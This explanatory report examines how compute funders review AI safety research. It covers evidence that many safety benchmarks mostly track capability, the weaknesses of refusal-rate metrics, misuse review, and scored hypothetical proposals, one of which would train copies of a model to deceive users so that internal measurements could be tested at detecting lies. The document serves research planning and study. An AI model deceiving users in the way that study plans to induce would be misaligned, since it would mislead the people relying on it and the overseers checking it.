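Researchers often measure progress in AI safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

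A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For ImageNet-A, an image test, vision models were compared by their accuracy on ordinary images.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
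| ANLI | Language questions designed to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

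A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can measure something important, such as whether models give truthful answers. But companies will probably improve those answers anyway as they train stronger models, so public computing time spent on the same goal may add little safety. A method that raises the score of one fixed model could still be valuable, but Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to stop controlling for capabilities in this way once a benchmark becomes popular. They also name grant applications as one reason researchers present capability work as safety work.

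Later studies support a distinction between models' knowledge and their tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. This fits the results for sycophancy, which is also a tendency. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It also finds that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than general improvement would predict.

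A benchmark whose scores don't track capability can still be a poor measure of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. On a benchmark called R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" earned a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. Reviewers who see a single high safety score therefore need to ask what it measures.

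*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. It found that 81 percent tested only known risks in predetermined ways, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which don't account for how often users make a dangerous request or how serious the harm would be.

Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often users make them. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content. By this formula, it would give about one answer about self-harm and about 900 answers with sexual content per 100,000 queries, although their table lists a lower figure for sexual content that does not match the formula.

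A project that raised the refusal rate for self-harm requests to 100 percent would get a perfect benchmark score but prevent only about one harmful answer per 100,000 queries. It might still be worthwhile, because one answer about self-harm can do great damage, but reviewers could not judge its worth from the refusal rate.

### Research that could be misused

Neither INCITE's review questions nor the NAIRR Pilot's criteria cover whether someone could misuse the research. Biology funders have more experience with this. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust and two public research councils ask applicants to consider the risk of misuse and tell reviewers to raise any concerns of their own.

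The US government went further in 2017 by requiring a second review of experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or deadly. After a proposal passed ordinary scientific review, a separate group with expertise in several fields weighed its risks against its benefits and considered whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The group also considered whether the laboratory could work safely and how it would communicate its results. The government has since revised these rules, but a second review of this kind would also suit the riskiest AI projects.

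Most AI safety proposals would not need a separate review for dangerous research. Biologists can start such a review from lists of dangerous organisms and experiments, but AI has no equally settled list. A funder could still ask whether the team will release altered model weights, publish a working attack or run agents with internet access, and whether its methods might make models much more capable.

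The highest-rated research area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues was forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow. One respondent worried that such research could also advance dangerous capabilities and so cancel out its safety benefit. A review panel asked only to rate a proposal's importance might never discuss this risk.

A second review also cannot catch dangers that nobody has thought of. Only two of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Funders therefore need the right to pause a project when its early results are alarming, in addition to requiring a form beforehand.

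### Two hypothetical proposals

Suppose two teams each request 500,000 node-hours on Frontier.

An experienced team wants to make a large open model more robust to misleading or altered text. The team has already raised smaller models' scores on ANLI and a similar benchmark, AdvGLUE. Its software runs well on hundreds of nodes, and each of the project's milestones is a higher score.

A newer team wants to find out whether measurements inside a model can reveal when it is lying. It plans to train copies of a large open model to deceive users about certain subjects, then see whether the measurements detect the deception. The method has worked once on a small model but may fail on a large one, and there is no accepted benchmark for it.

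A panel might score the proposals from 1 to 5 on INCITE's questions as follows. INCITE itself asks for written answers and an overall rating.

| INCITE's questions | Robustness | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and likely impact | 3 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 5 |
| Valid methods | 5 | 3 |
| Clear milestones | 5 | 3 |
| Qualified team | 5 | 3 |
| Need for the machine and estimate of hours | 4 | 3 |
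| **Total** | **24** | **21** |

The robustness study has more total points, but the deception test would rank higher because INCITE ranks proposals by impact first. If the panel swapped the two impact scores, the robustness study would lead on both impact and total points. The ranking therefore depends on how the panel judges impact, which is the question safety researchers are most likely to disagree on.

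The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues would probably favour the deception test. They rated the importance of research on evaluating deception and related behaviour at 4.75 on average, and it ranked third of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Robustness to altered inputs averaged 3.25 and ranked 65th. But only four experts rated the importance of each of these two areas, and general machine-learning researchers might be more impressed by the benchmarks.

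The deception team could also improve its chances by rewriting its milestones. INCITE can give a "very good" rating even to a project that needs to explore new techniques, but it expects clear milestones. The team could state which result on a medium-sized model would justify moving on to the large one.

Now suppose both teams apply to the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 call with smaller, six-month versions of their projects:

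| NAIRR Pilot's criteria | Robustness | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the theme | 5 | 5 |
| Readiness and near-term progress | 5 | 2 |
| Technical feasibility | 5 | 3 |
| Need for the computers on offer | 4 | 4 |
| Team's computing experience | 5 | 3 |
| Estimate of resources | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **29** | **20** |

Both proposals fit the NAIRR Pilot's theme, and its other criteria mostly reward preparation. Even if reviewers cut the robustness study's score for fit to 2, the study would win 26 points to 20. With that lower score, the deception test would overtake it only if fit counted more than three times as much as each other criterion.

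The robustness team could make its project much more useful by switching to a jailbreak benchmark. More capable models already tend to do better on ANLI and AdvGLUE. On the three jailbreak tests used by Ren and colleagues, they tended to do slightly worse, with correlations between capability and score of −28 to −43 percent. A study of jailbreaks would therefore address a problem that may remain as models improve. Neither programme tells its reviewers to check whether a proposal does this.

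### Ways to improve the review

Mixed panels would help with several of these problems. XSEDE paired its outside experts with at least one regular committee member, who kept the standards consistent. A safety panel could combine safety specialists with general AI researchers and measurement experts. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggested borrowing methods from experimental psychology, where researchers often have to check that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

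The choice of safety specialists would still matter. A commenter on the summit survey proposed judging an event's diversity by whether it invited the strongest critics from each school of thought. A funder could apply the same test to its review panel. It could then support some of the proposals that divide the panel, as ARPA-E's directors do.

Separate scores for merit and mission would make the decision easier to understand. A losing team cannot tell from ALCC's single score whether it fell short on merit or mission. In the INCITE example, suppose the first row becomes the mission score and the average of the other five becomes the merit score. The robustness study then gets 4.2 for merit and 3 for mission, while the deception test gets 3.4 and 4. If the funder requires at least 3 for merit and then ranks by mission, both projects qualify and the deception test wins. Officials could set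 the mission, and safety researchers could advise on how well each project serves it.

Reserved time would spare some risky ideas from having to compete with well-prepared projects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set aside money in a similar way. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.2 and 1.3 programme solicitation call* describes a £59 million programme that aims to use mathematical proofs, scientific models and advanced AI to give numerical guarantees of safety. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts disagreed most about the area closest to this work, verifiable and robust AI architectures, so an ordinary panel might never have funded the programme.

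The funder can award reserve hours to a speculative project in stages. Suppose the deception test has a 20 percent chance of passing an early trial that takes 50,000 node-hours. If the team gets the other 450,000 only when the test passes, the project's expected use is 50,000 + 0.2 × 450,000 = 140,000 node-hours. The funder could start three such projects and expect to use 420,000 node-hours, less than the 500,000 in one full award.

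Reviewing projects after they produce results would correct some of the mistakes reviewers make beforehand. XSEDE's reviewers already looked at progress reports and publications when a team applied for a renewal. Reviewers of safety research should also ask whether the result holds on a newer and more capable model. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the *Safetywashing* findings, urges researchers to focus on problems that larger models do not solve. Testing results on a later model could show which projects had done so.

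The deception team could give its test to independent researchers, who would try it on models the team had never seen. If the test failed, a clear report of the failure should count in the team's favour at its next application. Otherwise, teams would have a strong reason to propose only experiments they expect to work.
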